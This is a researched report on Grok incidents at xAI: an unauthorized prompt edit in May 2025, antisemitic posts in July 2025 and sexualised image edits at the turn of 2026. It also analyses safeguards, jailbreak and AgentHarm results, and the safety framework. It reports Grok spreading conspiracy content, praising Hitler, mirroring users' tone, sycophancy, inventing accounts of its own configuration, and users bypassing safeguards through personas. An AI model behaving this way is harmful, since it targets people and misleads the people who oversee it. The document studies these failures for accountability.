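The May edit affected the @grok reply bot, so its results were public from the start. On 14 May, people who asked the bot about other subjects received replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk has promoted. In one example from Czopek's *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), a user asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got a reply that did not mention baseball. Aric Toler, an investigative reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

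xAI explained itself on Thursday night, in a statement that appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. At about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt. It "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". xAI did not publish the altered text. When users asked the bot, it described an instruction to accept the "white genocide" narrative as real and to bring it up even in reply to unrelated questions. *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa*, a newsletter article that repeats this description, warns that Grok is not a reliable witness. Models often invent such things, although this version does fit what the bot did.

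How long the change lasted is less clear. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that the off-topic replies continued for "several hours on Wednesday". On 15 May, however, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, which xAI later attributed to the same edit. The Decoder suggests that the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust mainstream narratives, and that Grok applied this instruction to the Holocaust, a subject the person editing the prompt may never have considered. If xAI was right about the cause, some effect of the edit outlasted the South African replies. xAI restored the earlier prompt but did not say when.

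X seems to have deleted many of the replies. If so, xAI corrected Grok's instructions while X removed the posts, which is one of the few visible signs of how the two companies divide this work.

xAI did not name the person responsible, and this time it did not describe them either. The Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) attributed the change to an xAI employee. That is the natural reading, since xAI went on to promise that its employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review, but the company never quite said it. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide* noticed the omission and speculated that Musk had made the change himself. The day before, he had shared a post presenting a roadside display of crosses as a memorial to murdered white farmers, and Grok had told users that the crosses stood for farmers of any race.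 Gizmodo admitted that it had no proof, and that staff might have acted on their own to please him.

xAI's most important admission was about procedure. It already had a review process for prompt changes, and someone had circumvented it. In February the employee apparently just didn't ask. By May a rule existed, but the system that put prompts into use evidently accepted an edit that nobody had approved.

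### The three promises and their record

xAI promised three things in its statement of 15 May:

- to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok"
- to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review
- to set up a team, working around the clock, to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

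The promise to publish prompts is the only one that outsiders can check in any detail. xAI began well. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that the collection included prompts for the reply bot, the button that explains posts on X, Grok 3, Grok 4 and the developer interface. Anthropic was the only other company in the comparison that published prompts, and its prompts did not cover its developer interface. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese developers had published nothing comparable for their leading systems.

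The collection was never complete, though. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts of July 2025 partly on an instruction that Willison could not find anywhere in the published history. The prompts for Grok's personas, including one meant to convince users of conspiracy theories, became public because Grok's own website exposed them, as told in 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. And the updates became rarer:

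| Period | Grok | Public prompt files |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | xAI restores the reply bot's prompt | First files appear |
| July 2025 | Antisemitic posts; release of Grok 4 | Updates, with at least one instruction missing |
| September 2025 | Release of Grok 4 Fast | Update on 2 September, then none until at least late October |
| November 2025 | Release of Grok 4.1 | Update on 18 November, a day after the model card |
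| April to August 2026 | Release of Grok 4.20, 4.5 and 4.6 | No update by September 2026 |

SpaceXAI was still using its GitHub account in September 2026, when it updated three other collections on the 10th. The public was also still interested in the prompts, and the number of unresolved comments on them rose from 46 in SpaceXAI's listing of late October 2025 to 66 by the following September. In April 2026, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the system prompts of its chat products. He did not mention xAI, whose files were then five months old. xAI seems to have kept its promise to publish the prompts, imperfectly, for about six months and then let it lapse.

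It is unknown whether xAI kept its promise to review prompt changes. In a letter dated 21 July 2025, sixteen members of Congress asked Musk what checks xAI had put in place since May (U.S. Senate, 2025), but no public answer seems to exist. Review also only helps if reviewers reject bad changes. That July, xAI itself posted the instruction telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, so the instruction was either approved or never reviewed.

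There is slightly more evidence about monitoring. In its August 2025 framework, xAI claimed to respond rapidly but gave no staffing numbers or response times. According to the letter from Congress, Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times within an hour that July. A team may well have been on duty, but it didn't act fast enough to prevent that.

### What a published prompt cannot show

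Even a complete and current collection on GitHub might not show the exact text that reaches the model, because xAI's files are mostly templates in a language called Jinja, which lets software fill in blanks and include or skip passages for each request. The files also don't show who at the company proposed a line, who approved it, or how long it was in use before somebody copied it to GitHub.

The prompt is also not the only thing that shapes Grok's answers. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer identified Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation on X, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might be steering the model by other means, such as further training. That is plausible, but different search results or ordinary randomness could also explain the change. When someone called for more openness about these other means, Babuschkin replied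 "Good point".

The greatest limit of publishing prompts is that people can't reliably predict an instruction's effects by reading it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. A reviewer who saw a line about distrusting mainstream narratives might have objected to its politics without foreseeing Holocaust denial. Finding such effects requires running the model with the new prompt and reading its answers, and xAI did not promise to do that in May.

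### Why the prompt matters to the framework

The system prompt is one of the safeguards that xAI's framework depends on, so the May incident, in which Grok changed the subject to South Africa, is relevant to the framework. The incident caused no deaths, and its harm was far less severe than the catastrophes the framework lists.

xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), dated two days before the February weekend, gave examples of safeguards the company might use: refusal training, filters, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model's internal processing when it heads towards hazardous output. System prompts were not among the examples. xAI added them in August as a protection against catastrophic misuse, to enforce its basic refusal policy. By then, someone had changed a prompt without permission in two separate incidents.

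The prompt was particularly important for preventing cyberattacks. In the December 2025 version, xAI wrote that it "currently relies on our basic refusal policy" to prevent them, because its models were still weaker than human professionals. Under that policy, xAI trains the model to refuse and also instructs it to refuse in the prompt. The May edit showed that at least one person could rewrite a live product's prompt in the middle of the night without approval. That person used the access to make a change that reflected their politics, which is a poor measure of how much damage the same access could have done.

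The best reply is that xAI doesn't depend on any one safeguard. It describes "redundant layers", and an edit to the prompt leaves the training and the filters in place. Test results support this reply. The model card for Grok 4.20 reports that the model's rate of compliance with harmful chat requests rounded to zero at two decimal places, even when testers used a "system jailbreak", which apparently means hostile text in the system prompt. The input filter also blocked almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. An employee who deleted the refusal instruction from that model's prompt would probably not have made it give advice on weapons.

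The reply is much weaker where Grok acts as an agent. On AgentHarm, a test of explicitly malicious tasks such as fraud and cybercrime, Grok 4.20 complied 30% of the time without any jailbreak attempt. In xAI's audit, described in the previous section, a system prompt that encouraged misuse raised cooperation from 18% to 32%, so the prompt still affected the model's behavior after training.

How much this matters depends on the filter. If the filter misses a share *f* of dangerous requests, and the model carries out a share *m*(*s*) of those under system prompt *s*, then the share that succeeds is *f* × *m*(*s*). With *f* at 3%, the miss rate of Grok 4.1's biology filter, and *m* at the audit's 18% and 32%, the bad prompt raises the result from about 0.5% to 1%, which is still small. With no filter, the result rises from 18% to 32%. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from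 different models and tests, and the calculation assumes that the model is no more likely to carry out the requests the filter misses than the ones it catches. But it suggests that the layers protect well against biological and chemical weapons, for which xAI has built narrow filters, and less well against misuse that no filter covers.

xAI has since strengthened the other layers. In the June 2026 framework, xAI added moderation filters and monitoring to its defences against cyberattacks, and it named insiders among the threats that its security measures should address. Those measures include encrypting the weights and limiting access by role. They may restrict who can edit a prompt too, but the text doesn't say so, and someone inside the company can change a prompt without stealing anything.

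The reply therefore rebuts the claim that a careless prompt edit would by itself cause a catastrophe. It does not justify weak control over the prompt, because a layer that one person can remove adds little redundancy. Better control would take fairly little work. For Grok 4 Fast, xAI already placed a fixed reminder of its safety policy before outside developers' instructions. It could protect the reply bot's refusal instructions in the same way, separately from the lines about tone and politics. The deployment system could also reject any edit unless a second person has approved it and the refusal tests have been rerun.

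## The antisemitic posts of July 2025

Less than eight weeks after xAI promised that employees could no longer change Grok's prompt without review, the @grok reply bot posted praise of Adolf Hitler on X for much of a day. This time xAI blamed a software update, which it said had accidentally switched old instructions back on, rather than an employee. Musk gave two explanations, one of which is hard to reconcile with xAI's, and several outsiders suspected that the company had changed the model itself.

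### From the July 4 weekend to the apology

Musk had wanted to change Grok for weeks. In June he criticized it for "parroting legacy media", as NPR reported, and asked X users to post politically incorrect but true statements that xAI could use for training. Many replies were false. Czopek found claims that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths and that second-hand smoke was not real. xAI has not said whether it trained on any of the replies.

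The main events, in Pacific time, were these:

- On Friday 4 July, Musk wrote that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly" and that users should notice a difference.
- On Sunday 6 July, xAI told Grok in its published prompt to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. NPR and JNS, a Jewish news agency, give this date, while a programmer quoted by Fortune (2025) put the change on Monday. Also on Sunday, according to Gizmodo, Grok claimed that Jewish executives control Hollywood.
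- On Monday 7 July, at about 11 pm, xAI updated the code that prepares the reply bot's input.
- On the morning of Tuesday 8 July, xAI's staff noticed "undesired responses" and began to investigate.
- At 3:13 that afternoon, a little over 16 hours after the update, xAI disabled the bot. Peters, in *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, reported that it had stopped writing text, and that by evening the "politically incorrect" line was gone from the public prompt files.
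- On Wednesday 9 July, Musk released Grok 4, without a safety report, to replace Grok 3.
- Overnight between 11 and 12 July, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior" through the @grok account. The bot was answering users again by then.

Many of Grok's worst posts were about a troll account with a Jewish-sounding name that seemed to celebrate the deaths of children in a Texas flood. Grok treated the surname as part of a pattern, named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with it, and wrote approvingly of camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character. In other threads, it wrote rape scenarios about a real X user and suggested how to break into his house, according to Jewish Insider.

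The posts survive mostly as screenshots. The blogger thezvi pointed out in *No, Grok, No* that people were trying to get outrageous answers and sharing the worst ones, and that a message to Grok can contain invisible instructions that a screenshot does not show. These are good reasons to doubt any single example, but xAI confirmed the episode itself.

### The old instructions

xAI's explanation was far more detailed than the one it gave in May. A Dutch web page, *groks instructies*, reproduces the whole thread. xAI wrote that the cause was "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that runs before the model and assembles what it will read. The update triggered an "unintended action" that added a block of deprecated instructions, which xAI had retired but evidently not deleted. In the notation used earlier, the system prompt *s* changed and the weights *θ* did not. xAI called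 the cause "independent of the underlying language model".

The block had eleven instructions, most of them harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and leaving out links. To find the harmful ones, xAI ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see whether the fault went away, and blamed three lines. One was to tell it like it is, without fear of offending "people who are politically correct". Another was to understand a post's tone, context and language and "Reflect that in your response." The third was to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

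These could combine when someone writes a hateful post and tags the bot. The software passes the thread to the model, along with instructions to match its tone, entertain the user and not worry about giving offence. The model writes a hateful reply, which becomes part of the thread it reads when the next person tags it. xAI described most of this sequence, including how the bot reinforced hate speech already in a thread. The role of the bot's own replies is an inference, but xAI soon treated them as a hazard. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of ideological bias in language models, reproduces the prompt that xAI deployed with Grok 4, which includes an instruction to reject any "inappropriate or vulgar prior interactions produced by Grok" found on X or the web.

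xAI had good reason for such a rule. The viral meme that Grok 4 found when users asked for its surname was "MechaHitler", as xAI acknowledged in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). So a week after the company had removed the old instructions, a different model was picking up their results from the internet.

Two other pieces of evidence support xAI's account. First, Thezvi noted that, by all reports, only the public bot malfunctioned, while the private Grok tab on X worked normally. If both used the same model, the fault must have been outside the model. Second, the weakness xAI described is real. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) examined 182,707 public threads involving the bot from March to early October 2025. It found the bot generally robust against direct abuse, but users could bypass its safeguards by getting it to adopt a persona or copy a tone. This also means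 the model was prone to mirroring in general, so the old instructions probably amplified an existing fault.

Some of the retired text may have been fairly recent. The line "You are extremely skeptical" was in the bot's published prompt in May, and xAI did not include it among the lines it blamed for the posts.

xAI did not publish how many posts it tested, how often the bot misbehaved with and without each line, or which version of the model it used. Its account of its testing is also awkward. In the same thread, it said that before releasing changes it tests the whole bot, including the special prompt, against "the distribution of personas on X". Either nobody ran those tests on this update or the tests missed a very conspicuous failure. A third possibility is that xAI tested the prompt it meant to use, and the software then assembled a different one. If so, the company needed to test the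 text that actually reached the model.

### Musk's explanations and the suspicion of a new model

On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "Too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially." His explanation mostly fits xAI's later account, though it puts more of the blame on users. It can't account for every reply, because Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that some contained Nazi references nobody had asked for.

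Musk's second explanation fits less well with xAI's statement that the cause was independent of the model. On 12 July, the date of the apology and hours after that statement, he complained that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both left-wing bias and "mechahitler". In a post reproduced by Maginative, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix this with the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He expected the next foundation model to be much better.

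The two statements can both be true if "independent" means only that the model had not changed. A prompt's effect depends on what the model learned in training, and an instruction to match a user's tone is dangerous only if the model will match a Nazi's. Members of the House of Representatives made a similar point in a letter to Musk on 10 July. They asked why a reasonable observer shouldn't conclude that the bias was in Grok's training data and weights if it produced such material once xAI removed certain filters.

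Others thought xAI had also changed the model. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought the update was probably a "soft launch" of Grok 4. In Click2Houston's *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025), Ringer said that a fix would probably require retraining, and that filters and prompt edits would be "Band-Aids". The soft-launch explanation looks less likely now, because Grok 4 officially took over the next day and the flood of Nazi posts apparently did not return.

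Writing on 9 July, before anyone outside xAI knew about the old instructions, Thezvi suspected fine-tuning rather than the addition of the "politically incorrect" line to the prompt. He was very confident that adding the line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar. He also considered emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area, such as writing insecure code, makes it malicious more generally. An attempt to train Grok out of its perceived left-wing bias might have gone wrong in that way. Wyatt Walls, the X user who had publicised Grok's hidden instruction in February, pointed to a larger prompt change two days earlier that had removed warnings about trusting X posts and search results.

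Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, rejected the fine-tuning theory in an August letter to House members, writing that the incident had involved no change to the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning. A firm written statement to legislators deserves some weight, but this one covers only the incident of 7 and 8 July. xAI has never explained what it "improved significantly" on 4 July.

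That gap matters because the trouble started before the code update. The claim about Hollywood came on 6 July, more than a day before the old instructions returned, so they cannot have caused it. Thezvi collected strongly partisan answers from the same weekend, including one that called electing more Democrats "detrimental". One user noted that the public prompt had not changed yet, and suspected the system that finds sources for the bot. The earlier antisemitism was milder, and some of it came in reply to leading questions, but something had already moved the bot in that direction.

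### What would separate the explanations

An experiment could settle much of this. Take a fixed set of real threads from X and let *h*(*s*, *θ*) be the share of hateful replies that a model with weights *θ* gives under prompt *s*. The explanations then make different predictions:

| Explanation | Model of 8 July, without the old lines | Same model, with them | Another company's model, with them |
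|---|---|---|---|
| The old instructions were enough by themselves | Low | High | High |
| The foundation model made the instructions dangerous | Low | High | Low |
| xAI had released or fine-tuned a faulty model | High | High | Low |

Only xAI can fill in the first two columns, because it has the weights and the records of which model was running. Its ablations made this kind of comparison, but without figures they show little more than that the old lines made things worse. Anyone could run the last test, since xAI has published the lines, but nobody seems to have reported doing so.

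Outside tests have varied other parts of the prompt. The New York Times asked Grok political questions under successive versions of the prompt, and The Decoder summarised the results. After the 6 July edit, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents since 2016. By 11 July, xAI's updates had pushed its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, although it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. This is good evidence that editing a prompt can quickly shift a model's politics, within limits, but the tests did not cover hate speech. *Don't Change My View* also used Grok 4's deployed prompt as the neutral baseline in an experiment with different prompts, but that experiment was also about ideology and used a later model.

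xAI also ran an accidental experiment of its own, because it put the "politically incorrect" line back. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised version asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims", and the bot was now to avoid engaging with users who seemed to be provoking it. It did not go back to praising Hitler. The line was therefore probably not enough to cause the posts, as thezvi had thought. The comparison is a rough one, since xAI had replaced the model and added other safeguards in the same week.

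On the available evidence, the old instructions probably triggered the surge in antisemitic posts on 8 July, and the model's training probably determined how bad it became. xAI's account does not fully explain posts made before 11 pm on 7 July.

### The framework applied to the incident

In July 2025, the safety framework was still the draft that xAI had published in February. The table below lists the draft's steps in order, along with what xAI wrote in the final version of 20 August.

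| Step | February draft | What happened in July | August version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model covered? | Only models not yet in development | Grok 3 was already in use, so no | Yes, "AI models such as Grok" |
| Is the harm covered? | Mass violence, weapons, major cyberattacks, loss of control | Hate speech, and threats against one person | Same main risks, plus refusal of seriously harmful crimes |
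| Would a listed test catch it? | Tests of biology, hacking, lying and values | No | Adds sycophancy, with no limit |
| Who is responsible? | One owner each for mass-casualty weapons, cyber and loss of control | No obvious owner | Risk owners, areas not stated |
| Tell the police? | "Would" | xAI reported no such step | "May", if warranted |
| Cut off users involved? | "Would" | xAI reported no such step | "May" |
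| Shut the system down? | "Would" | Yes, after 16 hours | "May" |
| Hold a post-mortem? | "Would" | Yes, partly published after four days | "May" |

The draft did not apply to Grok 3, so strictly speaking the exercise ends at the first row. Even if it had applied, the incident would probably not have counted as loss of control. Under that heading, xAI worried about AI systems with "emergent value systems" at odds with humanity's interests, which might seem to describe a bot that calls itself MechaHitler. But xAI planned to look for such values by testing whether a model tends to seek power, spread copies of itself or resist correction. The reply bot did none of these things, and xAI could switch it off when it chose to.

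The instructions for breaking into a man's house are closer to the harms the draft addressed. The draft aimed in part to reduce the risk that Grok "might cause serious injury to people", and xAI said it trained Grok to refuse requests for help with "highly injurious malicious use". A reply that helps someone find and assault a named person is arguably a failure of that training. But the draft concentrated on events with more than 100 deaths, and none of its tests used a case with only one victim.

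The four incident steps also applied only to an "imminent threat of a significantly harmful event", and the shutdown clause concerned catastrophes. So, to its credit, xAI took two of the four steps when its own policy required neither. But the shutdown was slow. Staff noticed the problem in the morning and did not disable the bot until 3:13 pm, at least three hours later. xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as the reason for finally acting. The draft also described a post-mortem as a search for systemic causes, such as a poor safety culture. In the thread, xAI named the faulty code and the faulty lines but did not explain why retired instructions were still in a live system, who had approved the update, or why the bot had stayed on for so long.

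The August version improved on the earlier one by covering Grok, but neither of its numerical limits, on weapons queries and on lying, would have applied to the July posts. The closest match was sycophancy, which xAI said it measured with an evaluation first developed by Anthropic. A bot that adopts the views of whoever tags it is being sycophantic, and the test might have caught this if it had used the reply bot's real prompt on real threads. But xAI set the test in "regular conversational contexts", and no score on it would have stopped a release.

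The August version would have required less of xAI after the posts, because every incident step had become optional. Its promise to monitor Grok's replies on X added little, since xAI said staff were already monitoring the bot in July, and that had not prevented a long delay.

### Who spoke for Grok

xAI's public statements came from the @grok account, the same one that had posted the hate. This made it hard to tell the company from its product. At about 3 pm Pacific time on 8 July, the account described the posts as "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration". That was probably the bot's invention, and it contradicts what xAI later said about the model. About an hour later, the same account announced that xAI was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts" and had taken action to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to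 Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) attributed the statement to xAI. Staff presumably wrote it, since they had already turned off the automatic replies.

When asked about its behaviour, Grok had replied that "Elon's recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters". The House members cited this claim in their letter, although Grok's statements about its own settings were no more reliable than they had been in May.

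X said very little about the posts. It did not respond to questions for Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update* (2025), and neither X nor xAI explained whether Grok previously had any safeguard against hate speech. The new promise to block such material before Grok posts it suggests that there was no effective safeguard. It is also unclear which company deleted the posts. The @grok account said xAI was removing them, whereas TechRadar's *xAI debuts powerful Grok 4 AI model* credits X with deleting them and restricting the account.

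Linda Yaccarino, X's chief executive and the obvious person to speak for the platform, resigned on the morning of 9 July. In her announcement, she thanked Musk and wrote that "X enters a new chapter with @xai", as quoted in *Musk's Grok 4 launches one day after chatbot generated Hitler praise*, but did not mention the posts. She gave no reason for leaving after two years, and there is no good evidence that she left because of the posts. Her departure had reportedly been months in the making, and xAI insisted the timing was unrelated, according to TechRadar.

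Turkey and Poland both reacted that day. In Turkey, the bot had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan, his late mother and the country's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. The Associated Press' *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (2025) reports that Ankara's public prosecutor asked for restrictions on grounds of public order and a court ordered a ban. Maginative describes it as a block on some of Grok's content, so the ban may have been partial. In Poland, where the bot had been vulgar about politicians, the digital minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said he would report Grok to the European Commission for investigation and, "if necessary", a fine on X. He focused on X, although xAI had built the bot and written its instructions, because he was thinking of a law for platforms.

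In a 10 July letter to Musk as head of xAI, US House members including Tom Suozzi, Don Bacon and Josh Gottheimer asked what the company had recently changed and why, which safeguards had been in place, and whether X had filters to keep Grok's posts from children. They also called the posts "just the latest chapter" in X's history of enabling antisemitism, according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm*, from Gottheimer's office.

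Lim replied in an August letter, calling the episode "a bug, plain and simple" and saying it was "isolated to the bot's integration layer on X". xAI therefore accepted responsibility for the software connecting its model to the platform, even though the failure happened only on X. Suozzi said he was encouraged by such a thorough response, but warned companies racing to build successful products to guard against bigoted results.

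A second letter got less. Senators Jacky Rosen and James Lankford led a group of sixteen members from both parties, who dated their letter 21 July and sent it the next day, according to Axios' *Lawmakers press Musk on Grok's antisemitic language* (2025). The text, on a U.S. Senate website, has five main questions:

- how xAI reduces the risk of hate speech, including in its training data
- which safety tests it completes before updating Grok, and whether any concern antisemitism or violence against Jews
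- whether it followed a different process for the May change, and what checks it had added since
- whether it followed a different process for the 4 July update
- whether testing before either update had shown signs of antisemitism, and if so, why xAI had gone ahead.

The members wanted answers by 11 August. At a Senate hearing later that year, Rosen said that xAI had "failed to answer any of our questions", according to a transcript in her office's *During Rosen Questioning, Trump Administration Refuses to Directly Commit*. In her letter to the House, Lim addressed some of the same points, describing the cause and saying that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update. But xAI has not said publicly whether the review it promised in May applied to the code that went live on 7 July.

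## The sexualised image edits of December 2025 and January 2026

xAI had traced the incidents of February, May and July 2025 to changes that it called unauthorised or accidental. The sexualised images that spread across X at the turn of the year came from a feature the company had released on purpose. Anyone on X could ask the @grok reply bot to alter a photograph, including a photograph of a stranger, and the bot posted the result in the thread. Many users asked it to undress women, and some asked it to undress children.

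### How image editing reached X

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of an investigation into both companies, gives a detailed history of the feature and distinguishes three products. X Corp. provides "Grok on X", a private chat inside the platform. xAI operates the other two, the @grok account and the standalone Grok app and website. Anything the @grok account makes in a public thread is public by default, while results from Grok on X and the standalone app and website stay private unless the user shares them.

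The products gained their image features in stages:

- In August 2024, Grok on X began to generate images, using another company's model.
- In December 2024, xAI switched to its own model, Aurora, and added it to the standalone Grok as well.
- In March 2025, the @grok account began to make images from written requests. About a month later it could also edit existing ones.
- In July 2025, xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine in all three products. The new model was better at keeping a person's face recognisable after an edit.
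- On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including other people's. The button sent users to grok.com, where they could make the edit, then download it or post it on X.

The timing casts doubt on the many accounts that treat the button as the cause of what followed. The bot had been able to edit photographs for about eight months, and the button led to a different product. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images posted by the bot itself in the nine days before 31 December, a period that includes the button's first week. They counted more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed, about 14 times as many.

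On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body. The trend had already begun, but his posts probably drew far more people to the feature. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, thought the trend may have started with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as advertising. Other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who had not consented.

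Critics, including a European Commission spokesman, also blamed Grok's "Spicy" mode. It was a Grok Imagine setting for adult videos, according to a headline in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW*. Gold's *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* recounted that Musk was already promoting the mode in August 2025, when he compared it to the material that had helped VHS tapes succeed. In January 2026 he said that Grok's adult settings allowed American users "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans".

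The images on X typically showed real people in bikinis or underwear. Grok usually refused to produce nudity but agreed to put people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. It seems not to have covered bikini pictures of adult strangers, which were degrading but arguably not pornographic.

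The main difference between the bot and the app was that strangers could use the bot on each other in public. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned @grok between 25 December and 1 January. Nearly all were replies, and in 97.5% of those the person calling on the bot had not written the original post. That figure covers every kind of request, but at least a quarter of the mentions asked for an image. Someone who edited a photograph in the app still had to decide to publish it, whereas the bot on X published the edited image under the victim's own post.

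### Counting the images

The most widely quoted numbers come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The nonprofit drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and used an AI classifier to identify the sexualised ones. To identify children, it used an AI-assisted search to find candidates, and researchers then checked by eye whether the person was clearly under 18. Two other groups made their own counts.

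| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues | Bouchaud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| Dates of those images | 29 December to 8 January | 1 to 7 January | 25 December to 1 January |
| What counted | Photorealistic people in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | Sexualised images of women | People in minimal attire |
| Share of images | 65% | At least 41% | 53% |
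| Estimated total | 3,002,712 | 1.8 million | None |
| Children | 101 sexualised images, or about 23,338 in total | No estimate | 30 images of girls or young women in minimal attire |

The center's headline estimates have no margins of error, but the sample is enough to calculate the sampling error. For the 65% figure, the standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 20,000), or about 0.34 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of three million images plus or minus about 31,000. The estimate for children rests on only 101 cases, so its sampling error is proportionally larger. The standard error of that count is about √101, or 10, which gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 images.

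Errors by the classifier could be much larger. The center reports an F1 score of 95%. If *P* is the share of flagged images that really were sexualised, and *R* is the share of sexualised images that the classifier flagged, then

*F*1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

The true number is the number flagged multiplied by precision divided by recall. With an F1 of 0.95, that ratio could be anywhere from about 0.90 to 1.11, depending on whether the classifier mostly flagged too much or missed too much. The total for the 11 days could then be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million images, assuming the classifier did as well on this sample as it had in testing.

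The three studies agree fairly well once their definitions are taken into account. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the images with people in minimal attire showed women. That comes to about 43% of all images, close to the New York Times figure of 41%. The center found a higher share partly because it also counted men and children.

The two analyses agree less about children. Bouchaud's 30 images are 0.15% of his sample, compared with 0.5% in the center's. At his rate, the total would be about 7,000 instead of 23,000. His sample covers an earlier period, mostly before the surge, and he looked only at clothing. His more widely quoted figure, that 2% of images showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger, includes 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes.

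None of these totals is a count of victims or crimes. The center did not see the requests or the original photographs, so it could not tell which images altered a real person's picture, whether that person had consented, or whether the original was already sexual. Its definition also includes swimwear, and a sexualised picture of a child in swimwear may not meet a country's legal definition of abuse material. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) states that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This treats the center's estimate as a minimum and its broad category as a legal one. Musk made the opposite mistake when he said he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. Even if that was true, most of the concern was about children who were not fully naked.

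X was slow to remove the images Grok had posted. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X on 15 January. Some images remained available at their direct URLs even after X had deleted the posts.

### Tests of the app, the website and the bot

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) compared the iPhone app, the website and the @grok account. From November 2025 to January 2026, its testers used accounts for ages 13 to 17, on free and paid plans, and avoided technical tricks that most teenagers would not know. They found weaknesses everywhere, though not the same ones:

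- The website never asked for the user's age, so a teenager could open its sexual chat modes and adult companion characters.
- The app asked but did not check. Teenagers who gave their real age got a restricted version, yet even with "Kids Mode" on, the image generator could produce explicit, sexualised pictures.
- The @grok account, with its looser content rules, gave specific guidance on violence to a test user registered as 14 years old.

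The app therefore had the most protection for children, although that protection was easy to get around, and the bot had the widest audience. Common Sense Media did not publish success rates or any of the images it obtained, so its results show only that both products would sexualise a photograph, not whether the bot did so more readily than the app.

Other evidence confirms that the problem extended beyond X. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child abuse material, found that people had used the standalone app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. Outsiders can't estimate how many such images people made, because the results are private. xAI apparently can't either, since it told the Canadian commissioner that it had no reliable method for counting harmful images made in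 the standalone product.

### The restrictions, in order

xAI and X told the same commissioner that they had begun to investigate on 28 December, three days before Musk shared his bikini picture. For days they said little in public. A widely reported apology, for an image of two young girls, came from the bot after a user had asked it to write one, as Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out. On 1 January, an xAI employee told a user on X that the team was looking into tighter guardrails. Two days later, Musk warned that people who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. X's Safety account followed with a promise to delete illegal posts and suspend accounts, which dealt with the users and not with the bot.

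The companies then restricted the feature itself:

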